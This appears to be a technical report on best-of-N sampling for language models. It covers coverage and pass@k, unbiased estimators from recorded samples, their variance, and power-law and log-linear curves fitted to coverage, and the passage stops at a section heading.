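# Inference scaling laws for best-of-N sampling and verification

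## Best-of-N sampling and the quantities it is measured by

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get more accurate answers from a language model without retraining it. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, a user can sample N answers to a problem, judge them, and return the one judged best. Generating N answers takes roughly N times as much computation as generating one, plus the computation needed to judge them, so the practical question is how much the extra computation improves accuracy.

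How much the answers differ depends on a setting called the temperature. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At temperature zero the sampling program always takes the most likely token, so every run gives the same answer. At a positive temperature it draws the token at random from those probabilities, and a higher temperature raises the chance of drawing unlikely tokens. The best temperature depends on N. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that one of their models did best at 0.2 with one sample per problem and at 0.8 with a hundred, because a hundred attempts help only if they differ.

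A verifier is anything that judges candidate answers. For code, it may be a set of unit tests, which run the candidate program on known inputs and check the outputs. For formal mathematics, it may be a proof checker. It may also be a second language model acting as a judge, or a reward model, which is trained to give each candidate a numerical score. With a reward model, best-of-N sampling returns the candidate with the highest score.

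Other verifiers only accept or reject candidates, and two rates describe their accuracy. The true positive rate, T, is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts. The false positive rate, F, is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. A test suite that passes 90 of every 100 correct programs and 5 of every 100 wrong ones has T = 0.9 and F = 0.05. A reward model has no T or F until someone sets a score threshold for acceptance.

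*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) trained a verifier for school mathematics, drew 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one with the highest score. Chen and colleagues (2021) measured code-writing models by pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k programs passes the unit tests. They took the measure from earlier work on turning pseudocode into programs, for which *SPoC* (2019) had set a budget of trials per problem. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) sampled programs on a very large scale for competitive programming, filtered them on the example tests in the problem statement, clustered those that passed and submitted at most ten. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) proposed that repeated sampling has its own scaling laws.

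### Coverage

The single-attempt success probability, p, is the chance that one sample from a given model solves a given problem. It also depends on the prompt and the temperature.

Now draw N samples. One sample fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, which is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one sample is correct is what remains:

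coverage for one problem = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sample succeeds with probability p = 0.1, two samples give a 19% chance of at least one success. Ten samples all fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the chance of at least one success at N = 10 is about 65%. This is less than the sum of the ten individual chances, 100%, because some batches contain more than one success. Reaching 95% takes 29 samples. When p is small, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN), so about 1/p samples give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 3/p samples give 95%.

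So the number of samples a problem needs depends heavily on p. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that a single sample from their largest model solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten samples, the chance of at least one success is nearly 100% for the easiest problem, 84% for the middle one and 5% for the hardest, which needs about 600 samples to reach 95%.

The formula's one assumption is conditional independence, meaning that every sample for a given problem has the same probability p of being correct, regardless of how the other samples turn out. Separate draws from the same prompt at the same settings meet this condition by construction. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked it on released samples from a small model, with 256 attempts at each of 500 competition mathematics problems in each of five sessions. They tested whether a problem's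 success rate varied between sessions by more than chance would explain. They estimated a correlation of 0.0007, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that a problem's attempts within a session are all right or all wrong. The test covered only one model at one temperature, but there was little reason to expect a different result. The assumption does fail when later attempts can see earlier ones, or when attempts change an environment they share.

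Each problem in a benchmark has its own probability p that a single sample is correct. Unless qualified, "coverage" means the probability that at least one of N samples is correct, averaged over the problems. It is the same quantity as pass@k, written here as pass@N, and one minus coverage is the miss rate. The probability must be computed for each problem before averaging, because averaging p first gives a different result. For example, two problems with p = 0.9 and p = 0.1 have coverage of 99% and 19% at N = 2, which average to 59%. Putting their average p of 0.5 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N gives 75% instead.

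The error can be large in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a model that solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries per problem would give 96% coverage. Coverage calculated from each problem's measured success rate is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The distribution of p across a benchmark's problems, called its difficulty distribution, therefore matters as much as the average p.

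Papers often use the same letter for different quantities in this list, so this report gives each its own. N is the number of samples the selector chooses from. Experimenters usually record a larger number per problem, M, so that they can estimate the result for every smaller N. Of these M samples, c are correct. V is the number of verifications per candidate, which can exceed one when the verifier is a language model whose verdict varies between calls.

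### From coverage to selected accuracy

High coverage does not mean that the user gets a correct answer. It means that a correct answer is somewhere in the pile. Selected accuracy is the probability that the one answer returned after selection is correct, and it splits exactly into two factors:

selected accuracy = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(a correct candidate is chosen, given that one exists)

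The split assumes only that the returned answer is one of the candidates. If the returned answer is correct, a correct candidate existed, so the two events on the right are together equivalent to the event on the left. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, call identities of this kind elementary accounting, useful for finding where a system loses chances to answer correctly. Over a benchmark, the left factor is coverage, and we call the other the selection factor.

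With p = 0.1 and N = 10, coverage is 65%. A perfect verifier has a selection factor of 1, so its selected accuracy is also 65%. A selector that picks at random returns a correct answer 10% of the time, the same as drawing one sample, so its selection factor is 0.10/0.65, or about 15%. Best-of-N therefore improves on a single sample only to the extent that the verifier selects better than chance.

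Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, break the same quantity down further. The number of correct candidates among N varies from batch to batch. Let A(j) be the chance that selection succeeds when exactly j of the N are correct. Then, for one problem,

selected accuracy = Σ (N choose j) p^j (1 − p)^(N−j) A(j), summed over j from 0 to N

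The terms before A(j) give the probability of getting j correct candidates and depend only on the model and the problem. The verifier affects only A(j). Picking at random gives A(j) = j/N, so the sum is p. A perfect verifier has A(j) = 1 for every j above zero, so the sum is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The selection factor can change as N grows, because a larger batch holds more correct candidates but also more wrong ones, and the verifier may rank some of the wrong ones above every correct one.

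How well coverage measures the performance of best-of-N sampling depends on the task. If the task is to prove a theorem in Lean, a formal language, a checker examines every step of the proof. It accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, so T is essentially 1 and F essentially 0. The user can run the checker on all N candidates and keep any that passes. Coverage is then a nearly complete measure of performance, though it doesn't capture whether the formal statement matches what the user meant.

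For school word problems, by contrast, Brown and colleagues computed coverage by using an answer key to record whether any of N answers was right. A user who needs the answer has no key, so some other method must choose among conflicting answers, and coverage is only an upper bound on how often it will choose correctly. Unit tests fall in between because a wrong program can pass them, and such verifier errors can limit selected accuracy no matter how many samples are drawn. Tests used for grading may also be unavailable in deployment. For example, Chen and colleagues describe an autocomplete tool that must show the user a single completion and has no tests to run.

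Yang and colleagues show how much the selection factor can matter when generation is held fixed. They saved three candidate programs for each of the 500 combinations of five models and 100 programming tasks, then compared ways of choosing among the three. When the model that wrote the programs picked one, 376 submissions were correct. Picking the program that passed the most public examples in the problem statement gave 453 correct submissions. Coverage was the same for both methods because the candidates were identical. Part of the difference arose because the judging step sometimes returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 of the lost submissions.

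Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability will reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Coverage at an unlimited budget is therefore uninformative. The useful questions are how fast coverage rises at affordable budgets and whether a verifier can find the rare correct answers.

### More samples and longer attempts

Best-of-N is one of several ways to use computation at inference time (also called test time), when a trained model is answering. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes parallel scaling, which draws many independent answers, from sequential scaling, which improves an answer in steps, and internal scaling, in which the model adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the task. Best-of-N is a form of parallel scaling, the only kind covered here. Each sample counts as one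 attempt, even if it contains pages of reasoning or a whole session of editing a code repository.

More samples raise N and leave p unchanged, whereas longer reasoning, when it helps, raises p. Bay and Yearick write the total compute as roughly N times the length of an attempt, so a user with a fixed compute budget must trade the number of attempts against their length. Doubling the length of each attempt halves the number of attempts. For a single problem with a perfect verifier, this improves the chance of success if the longer attempt's failure probability is below (1 − p)^2. At p = 0.1, the longer attempt must succeed more than 19% of the time. This threshold is lower with a weak verifier because the extra samples help less.

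*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared best-of-N with a model trained to revise its answers in sequence, and found that the better choice depends on the problem. Revision tended to suit easier problems, where the first attempt is often nearly right. Fresh samples or a search tended to suit harder ones, where the whole approach may need replacing. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N does not apply to revised answers, because they are not independent draws.

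Long reasoning and repeated sampling also have different limits. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, notes that long reasoning is a learned skill, and argues that in early reasoning models the gains stopped at about the lengths used in training. Repeated sampling is applied from outside the model, so training sets no such limit on N. But bad attempts must be discardable. Yang and colleagues observe that an agent acting in a live application may change its surroundings, so that a second attempt starts from a different state.

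### What an inference scaling law is

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates performance to the amount of some resource. The name comes from work on training, where *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that a model's prediction error on new text falls as a power law in the number of its parameters, the amount of training data and the computation spent. An inference scaling law relates performance to the computation spent on answering. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, use the phrase broadly, for error as a function of model size, the number of generated tokens and the method of choosing an answer. Here it has a narrower sense, in which the resource is N and the outcome is coverage or selected accuracy.

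A power law has the form y = A x^(−α). Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log A − α log x, so its graph is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in x multiplies y by the same factor. In a log-linear relation, each tenfold increase in N instead adds a fixed number of percentage points to coverage, so the graph is a straight line when only the N axis is logarithmic.

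Three invented curves that all start at 20% coverage show how different these shapes are.

| N | One problem with p = 0.2 | Miss rate halves per tenfold increase (power law) | Coverage gains 20 points per tenfold increase (log-linear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 60% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 80% | 60% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 90% | 80% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 100% |
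| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 97.5% | 120% |

The single problem is solved almost immediately. Its miss rate falls exponentially with N, so on log-log axes the curve gets steadily steeper instead of following a straight line. Under the power law, coverage keeps rising but never reaches 100%. The log-linear relation must fail at some N, since coverage cannot exceed 100%. Between N = 10 and N = 100, coverage rises by exactly 20 points under both the power law and the log-linear relation, so data over a short range of N may not be enough to distinguish them.

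A scaling law for coverage would reduce the sampling needed to forecast results at large budgets. Measuring coverage directly at N = 10,000 takes at least 10,000 samples for every problem, but a formula that held could predict the result from the first few hundred. Brown and colleagues compare this to training, where fitted laws give developers confidence that a large investment will pay off. At smaller budgets, the question is how many samples are worth paying for. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, observe that readers decide this from the curve of selected accuracy against N, usually choosing the point where it flattens. A law fitted to coverage cannot answer that question unless the verifier is close to perfect.

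## Estimating success rates from recorded samples without bias

The coverage formula 1 − (1 − p)^N needs p, which nobody observes. An experimenter sees only that c of M recorded samples were correct, and has to estimate coverage from those two numbers. The most direct method is to draw exactly N samples per problem and count the problems on which at least one is correct. This gives the right answer on average, but Chen and colleagues point out that it can have high variance, since each problem contributes only a yes or a no. They recorded more samples than they needed, 200 per problem for values of N up to 100, and used this formula:

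estimated coverage for one problem = 1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b exceeds a. The estimate for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

### Averaging over every subset

Any N of the M samples, picked without regard to which are correct, are N independent draws, so the chance that the batch contains a correct sample is the coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose we score each of the C(M, N) possible batches 1 if it contains a correct sample and 0 otherwise, then average the scores. Each score has the coverage as its expected value, so the average does too. This holds even though the batches overlap heavily, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent.

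The batches that score 0 can be counted without listing them. A batch scores 0 only when all N samples come from the M − c wrong ones, and there are C(M − c, N) such batches. Dividing by C(M, N), the total number of batches, and subtracting the result from one gives the formula. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove it this way in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, while Chen and colleagues get the same result by summing over the binomial distribution of c.

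Suppose 2 of 10 recorded samples are correct and N = 5. Of the 252 possible batches of five, 56 contain only wrong samples, so the estimated success rate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.778.

Estimating p by c/M and putting that into the coverage formula underestimates coverage on average. Here it gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.672. The calculation is equivalent to drawing five times from the ten recorded samples with replacement, so the same wrong sample can be drawn more than once, and a repeat adds no new chance of success.

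The shortcut underestimates coverage on average because it overestimates the miss rate, (1 − p)^N. For N of 2 or more, (1 − x)^N is a convex function of x, meaning that its graph bends upward. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Over repeated experiments c/M averages to p, so (1 − c/M)^N averages to at least (1 − p)^N, and to strictly more unless p is 0 or 1.

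This is a statement about averages, and on a particular batch the shortcut can be closer. If p is really 0.2, then coverage at N = 5 is 0.672, so an experimenter who happens to get c = 2 does better with the shortcut. But c varies from one experiment to the next:

| Correct samples out of 10 | Probability if p = 0.2 | Subset estimate at N = 5 | Shortcut at N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
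| 1 | 26.8% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 0.997 | 0.973 |
| Average | | 0.672 | 0.594 |

When M is large, the shortcut underestimates coverage by about N(N − 1)p(1 − p)^(N−1)/(2M). Because this error depends on M, it can distort comparisons between results based on different numbers of recorded samples. For a problem with p = 0.01, coverage at N = 100 is 63%, but the shortcut gives 47% on average from 100 recorded samples and 55% from 200. A laboratory could therefore raise its reported coverage just by recording more samples. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remained even when M was more than five times N.

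Calculating the subset formula directly runs into very large numbers. C(10000, 5000) has more than 3,000 digits, which overflows ordinary floating-point arithmetic, although the ratio in the formula always lies between 0 and 1. The way around this is to go through the correct samples one at a time and ask whether each one stays out of a random batch. The first stays out with probability 1 − N/M. Given that it did, the second stays out with probability 1 − N/(M − 1), and so on for all c of them. The survey *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022) writes the estimate in this form:

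1 − (1 − N/M) × (1 − N/(M − 1)) × … × (1 − N/(M − c + 1)), or simply 1 if M − c < N

With M = 10, c = 2 and N = 5, the product is 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9, and the estimate is 0.778 as before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses logarithms instead. It sums log(M − c − i) − log(M − i) for i from 0 to N − 1 and exponentiates the result to get the miss rate. This version also needs the exception for M − c < N, because it would otherwise take the logarithm of zero.

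### The matching estimator for scored samples

The subset argument works for selected accuracy too. Suppose a reward model has scored all M samples, and best-of-N returns the highest-scored member of a batch. Sort the samples from lowest score to highest, and let y_i be 1 if the i-th is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Sample i wins a batch when it is in the batch and the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 samples below it. That happens in C(i − 1, N − 1) of the C(M, N) batches, so

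estimated selected accuracy = Σ y_i × C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N), summed over i from N to M

Take four samples whose correctness, from lowest score to highest, is 1, 0, 1, 0. At N = 2 there are six pairs. Only the pair made of the second and fourth samples lacks a correct answer, so estimated coverage is 5/6. The weights of the four samples are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The correct ones are first and third, so estimated selected accuracy is 0 + 2/6, or 1/3. The same four samples supply the whole curve:

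| N | Estimated coverage | Estimated selected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

As batch size grows, coverage rises but selected accuracy falls, because the reward model scored a wrong answer highest and larger batches are more likely to include it. Four samples are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same with four thousand.

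If the scores are perfect, all c correct samples rank at the top, and their weights add up to 1 − C(M − c, N)/C(M, N). The coverage estimator is thus a special case of the ranked one. The weights can be computed without large numbers. The top sample has weight N/M, and the weight of each lower sample i is the weight of sample i + 1 times (i − N + 1)/i.

These weights come from work on reward models. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains how to take every subset at once and reuse the samples for different values of N. For the derivation, it cites an appendix of *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web. The WebGPT team used one reward model to pick answers and a second, trained on separate data, to score them. Their y_i is the second model's score, but any other measure of quality could be used. The resulting predictions matched human preferences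 well up to N = 64. The team expected them to be too high for sufficiently large N, where selection would begin to exploit the second model's errors as well. The estimator is therefore unbiased only for the score it is given and cannot correct errors in that score.

An estimator closely related to the coverage formula appeared earlier in *How many faces can be recognized?* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2016), which studies how to predict the fall in a classifier's accuracy as the number of categories grows. The method requires estimating a power of a success probability p from a count of successes. It uses an estimator from the theory of U-statistics, which are averages of a function over all subsets of a sample. With V successes in M trials, C(V, N)/C(M, N) is the unbiased estimator of p^N with the smallest variance. Counting failures instead of successes gives an estimator of (1 − p)^N,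 which Chen and colleagues subtract from 1.

Sorting software puts equal scores in an arbitrary order, so ties need some care. If the selector breaks ties at random, each tied sample should get the average of the weights at the tied positions. If the top two samples in the example above had equal scores, their weights of 2/6 and 3/6 would become 5/12 each, and selected accuracy at N = 2 would be 5/12. Sorting alone would give 1/3 or 1/2, depending on which of the two came last. With unit tests that only pass or fail a program, nearly every comparison is a tie, so arbitrary ordering can badly distort the result. If the selector has a fixed second criterion, such as preferring the shorter program, the sort should use that criterion too.

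The ranking method also requires each candidate's score to depend only on that candidate. It doesn't work for a judge that compares the candidates in a batch with one another, or for majority voting, which returns the most common answer. For majority voting, the experimenter can instead draw random subsets of N from the M recorded samples, run the vote on each, and average the results. This needs no new samples from the model, and 1,000 subsets bring the added random error below 1.6 percentage points per problem. The experimenter must draw each subset without replacement, so that no sample is counted twice, and handle ties as in actual use. Drawing more subsets doesn't replace collecting more samples, because the number of distinct subsets is limited and falls to one when N = M.

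### Why N cannot exceed M

Both estimators need at least N recorded samples per problem, as does any unbiased estimator of coverage. Walder and Karkhanis derive this limit from a theorem that Kolmogorov published in 1950.

Let f(c) be any estimator of coverage, that is, any rule that turns the number of correct samples into a number. Since c has a binomial distribution, the expected value of f(c) is

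Σ f(c) × C(M, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(M−c), summed over c from 0 to M

Each term is a polynomial in p of degree M, so the sum is a polynomial of degree at most M. An unbiased estimator would have to make this sum equal to 1 − (1 − p)^N for every p between 0 and 1. Two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical, and 1 − (1 − p)^N has degree N. If N is greater than M, the sum and 1 − (1 − p)^N cannot be identical, so no such f exists. Using the order of the successes as well as their number wouldn't help, because every sequence with c successes has the same probability, p^c(1 − p)^(M−c).

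One recorded sample is not enough to estimate coverage at N = 2 without bias. With one sample, any estimator f has expected value f(0)(1 − p) + f(1)p, which is linear in p. Coverage at N = 2 is 2p − p², which is quadratic, so no choice of f(0) and f(1) makes the two equal for every p.

Biased estimates exist for N > M, and some are useful, but they require an assumption about how p is distributed over the problems. The rule that sets the estimate to 1 whenever M − c < N applies to every problem once N exceeds M, even when c = 0. A program that applies this rule without first checking that N is at most M will report 100% coverage even for a model that solved none of the problems.

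### How uncertain the estimates are

An unbiased estimate can still be far off. The variance of the coverage estimator for one problem depends on how much its batches overlap. Two random batches of N that share j samples contain 2N − j different samples, so both are entirely wrong with probability (1 − p)^(2N−j). If they shared none, that probability would be (1 − p)^(2N). Averaging the difference over all pairs of batches gives the exact variance, which Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive along with similar results for other measures:

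variance = Σ P(j) × [(1 − p)^(2N−j) − (1 − p)^(2N)], summed over j from 1 to N

The probability that two random batches share exactly j samples is P(j) = C(N, j) × C(M − N, N − j)/C(M, N). Walder and Karkhanis show that when M is much larger than N, the variance is close to N²p(1 − p)^(2N−1)/M.

The estimate for a single hard problem is very uncertain. With p = 0.01 and M = 200, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points at N = 1, 22 points at N = 50 and 30 points at N = 100. Averaging over every subset of N samples helps only moderately when N is close to M. At N = 100, splitting the 200 samples into two separate batches would give a standard error of 34 points, and using a single batch would give 48. Averaging over problems makes the benchmark figure usable. On 164 problems of this kind, the size of Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the standard error at N = 100 falls from 30 points to 2.3.

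In practice p is unknown, so an experimenter substitutes c/M into the variance formula. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the estimated standard error is then zero whenever c is 0 or M, even though p may not be exactly 0 or 1. A problem with p = 0.01 yields no correct answer in 200 attempts about 13% of the time. When that happens, its estimated coverage and error bar are both zero at every N. Benchmarks with many such problems get error bars that are too narrow, and the hardest problems matter most at large N.

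The scored estimator has a similar weakness near the top of the ranking. At N = M/2, the highest-scored sample carries half of the total weight, and the top three carry about seven-eighths. The estimate for one problem therefore depends mostly on a few answers, however large M is.

The points on one curve also share their errors, because they all come from the same counts. If a model got lucky on a few hard problems, its estimated coverage is too high at every N. For the problem with p = 0.01 and M = 200, the errors at N = 50 and N = 100 have a correlation of about 0.97. These shared errors make the curve look smooth, but a smooth curve is not necessarily accurate. Fitting a formula to fifty points as though they were independent measurements gives error bars that are much too small. A better method is to resample whole problems with replacement, recompute the entire curve and repeat the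 fit each time. Fitting on a logarithmic scale also reintroduces bias, because Jensen's inequality implies that the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is biased.

### More problems or more samples

Whether an experimenter should add problems or samples depends on what the benchmark is for. It may be the thing of interest in itself, or it may stand for a larger population of problems, such as all competition mathematics. In the second case the choice of problems is another source of error. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the average single-attempt accuracy into two parts. Write Q for the number of problems:

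variance = (variance of p between problems)/Q + (average of p(1 − p))/(QM)

More samples per problem shrink only the second part, while more problems shrink both. For a fixed total of QM attempts, raising Q shrinks the first part and leaves the second unchanged, so the best estimate of average accuracy comes from many problems with one attempt each. Estimating coverage, however, requires at least N samples on every problem. New problems are also often harder to obtain than new samples.

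Treating repeated attempts at the same task as separate tasks can badly overstate precision. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 20 attempts at each. The average accuracy was 48%. Its standard error was 7.3 points when they grouped the attempts by task, and 2.5 points when they treated all 400 attempts as separate tasks. As the number of attempts per task increased, the second standard error kept shrinking towards zero, but the first did not.

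Bay and Yearick express the same point as an effective sample size. Let r be the correlation between two attempts at the same problem, when the problem itself is a random draw from the population. Then M attempts carry as much information about average accuracy as

M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

attempts at separate problems. With r = 0.1, ten attempts are worth 5.3, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9. The limit is 1/r, here 10, however many samples the experimenter draws. In the simulation with evenly spread probabilities r is 1/3, so no number of attempts at one task is worth more than three.

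This r is consistent with the near-zero correlation that Bay and Yearick measured, because theirs was between attempts at a single problem. When a problem's difficulty is unknown, a success suggests that the problem is easy, which makes another success more likely. So r measures how widely difficulty varies. It equals the variance of p between problems divided by s(1 − s), where s is the average of p.

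Bay and Yearick treat the limit as a reason to stop sampling early when scoring a benchmark. This reasoning holds only if the problems represent a larger population. If the benchmark is treated as fixed, the spread of difficulty is not an error, and the uncertainty keeps falling in proportion to 1/M. Bay and Yearick also note that the formula is exact only for average accuracy, not for coverage. An r of 0.1 therefore does not justify recording only ten samples for a curve that runs to N = 100.

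Comparing two models on the same problems removes much of the error from the choice of problems, because an easy problem tends to raise both scores. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 104 tasks about handling bookings. Its accuracy was 53.4% before and 62.7% after, each with a standard error of more than 3 points. The difference of 9.3 points had a standard error of 1.1. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would have given a standard error of about 4.8.

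### The case for a Bayesian replacement

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k is a poor way to rank models because its variance is high, especially when N is close to M, and rankings on small benchmarks can change from one run to the next. They also object that the variance has no closed formula, so experimenters must estimate it by resampling. Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact expression for the variance, which resolves this last objection but not the others.

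Hariri and colleagues instead estimate the success rate p itself. They start from a prior distribution, which describes what the experimenter believes about p before seeing any data, and update it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, c correct samples out of M give an estimate of (c + 1)/(M + 2). A benchmark's score is the average of the estimates for its problems, and a formula gives the score's uncertainty. They advise against naming a winner when two models' uncertainty intervals overlap. The method can also handle more than two outcomes, such as partly correct answers or refusals, and can use results from an earlier version of a model as the prior.

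One advantage of the estimate is that it still includes uncertainty when a problem has no successes. For c = 0 and M = 10, it is 1/12, or 8.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, whereas the usual formula gives 0% with no uncertainty. However, the estimate is biased. On a benchmark of problems that a model can never solve, ten samples per problem would give the model a score of 8.3%. The bias doesn't affect rankings when every model has the same number of samples, because (c + 1)/(M + 2) then orders models exactly as c/M does. With a uniform prior, the proposal therefore ranks models by average accuracy and adds a better measure of uncertainty.

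Hariri and colleagues tested their method on eleven models and four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts at each problem. They measured how many attempts a method needed before its ranking of the models settled on the reference ranking from all 80. On one competition, their method needed about 44 on average, against about 70 for pass@k with k between 2 and 8. On another, it needed 27, against 49 for pass@k. On the remaining two, pass@k often failed to reach the reference ranking.

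However, the reference was the ranking by average accuracy, which favours a method that ranks by average accuracy. Pass@k measures something else, so it can correctly give a different ranking. For example, one model might always solve half of the problems and never solve the rest, while another solves every problem 40% of the time. The first is better with one attempt, at 50% against 40%. With five attempts its coverage is still 50%, while the second model's is 92%. The second model is therefore the right choice for a user who has a good verifier and can run five attempts, but even a very precise estimate of average accuracy would not show this.

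Hariri and colleagues' argument is stronger when the goal is to compare models' typical performance. Milletarì and Kundu found a clear difference between two versions of one model with a single attempt, but across all the tasks the confidence intervals for the difference in coverage at N = 5 and N = 20 both included zero. Studying how coverage grows with N still requires the subset estimator, though, because average accuracy gives only the first point on the curve.

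## Curves fitted to coverage as the number of samples grows

With enough recorded samples, the subset estimator gives coverage at every N up to M. The next step is to find a formula that describes the curve. The best-known one comes from experiments that Brown and colleagues released in July 2024, on five tasks:

| Task | Problems | Samples per problem | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
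| GSM8K (school word problems) | 128 | 10,000 | The final answer matches the key |
| MATH (harder word problems) | 128 | 10,000 | The final answer matches the key |
| MiniF2F-MATH (formal theorems) | 130 | 10,000 | The Lean checker accepts the proof |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | 140 | 10,000 | The program passes the test cases |
| SWE-bench Lite (real GitHub issues) | 300 | 250 | The edited code passes the repository's tests |

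They ran two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the first four tasks. The fifth task needed a longer context than those models support, so they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with software for browsing and editing a repository. Each sample on that task is a whole editing session, so they drew fewer samples. On MATH and CodeContests they also tested the base version of the smaller Llama model, two of Google's Gemma models and eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

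Coverage rose smoothly on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, or ten of the 140 problems. Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. The exception was the Pythia family on CodeContests, where none of the eight models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

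Extra samples could also be cheaper than a better model. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for about $11 in total, while one GPT-4o attempt per issue solved 24% for $39. With the same amount of computation, the smaller Llama model had higher coverage than the larger one on three tasks, but the larger one was almost always better on CodeContests.

These models and prices are long out of date. The results were evidence that models of that generation could produce correct answers to many problems they nearly always got wrong, and that the gain from drawing more samples was regular enough to be worth modelling.

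### Three candidate formulas

Brown and colleagues describe their curves in two ways. They call the growth of coverage often log-linear, as Ryan Greenblatt had earlier found when sampling solutions to the ARC puzzles, and they also fit an exponentiated power law. Other researchers use a power law in the miss rate. The three formulas are:

- log-linear: coverage = u + v log₁₀ N
- exponentiated power law: coverage = exp(a N^b), with a and b negative
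- power law in the miss rate: 1 − coverage = A N^(−α)

The log-linear formula starts at u and eventually passes 100%, so it can only describe part of a curve.

The exponentiated power law starts at e^a and approaches 100% without reaching it. Brown and colleagues adapted it from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which used a power law to relate the average logarithm of a model's pass rate on coding problems to its training compute. With N on a logarithmic axis, the curve is S-shaped and steepest where coverage is 1/e, or about 37%. Its slope stays at or above three quarters of that maximum from roughly 15% to 65% coverage. If b is −0.2, this nearly straight stretch covers more than a thousandfold increase in N. The same data can therefore look log-linear and also fit an exponentiated power law.

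On SWE-bench Lite, a log-linear curve and an exponentiated power law drawn through the published coverage values at N = 1 and N = 250 never differ by more than one percentage point between those two points. At N = 5 they give 27.6% and 26.9% respectively, both slightly below the measured 29.6%. But at N = 100,000 the log-linear curve gives 99% and the exponentiated power law 85%.

The miss-rate power law can fail at small N instead, where it can give a miss rate above 100% because nothing keeps A below 1. It is meant for large N, where it also approaches full coverage. Bay and Yearick point out that this approach is slow. Halving the miss rate takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples, which is 4 times as many when α = 0.5 and 32 times as many when α = 0.2. For a single problem, the miss rate falls exponentially, so each halving takes only a fixed number of extra samples.

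When coverage is near one, the last two formulas agree. Write m for the miss rate. Taking the logarithm of the exponentiated power law gives −log(1 − m) = |a| N^b, and the left side can be expanded as

−log(1 − m) = m + m²/2 + m³/3 + …

When m is small, the first term dominates, so m is close to |a| N^b, which is the miss-rate power law with A = |a| and α = −b. At a miss rate of 2%, m and |a| N^b differ by about 1% of their value. At a miss rate of 50%, |a| N^b is 0.69, and at 90% it is 2.3, so the two formulas diverge when coverage is low.

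Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted the miss-rate version to Brown and colleagues' curves, adding a ceiling parameter that multiplies the whole expression so that coverage can level off below 100%. Typical values of α were about 0.35, so each halving of the remaining gap to the ceiling requires about seven times as many samples. Levi derived this curve by assuming that problems differ in difficulty. A second formula, which assumes instead that successive attempts are correlated, also matched the data well at large N. The shape of the curve alone therefore could not rule out the second assumption, though the near-zero correlation that Bay and Yearick measured counts against it.

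### An example from two published points

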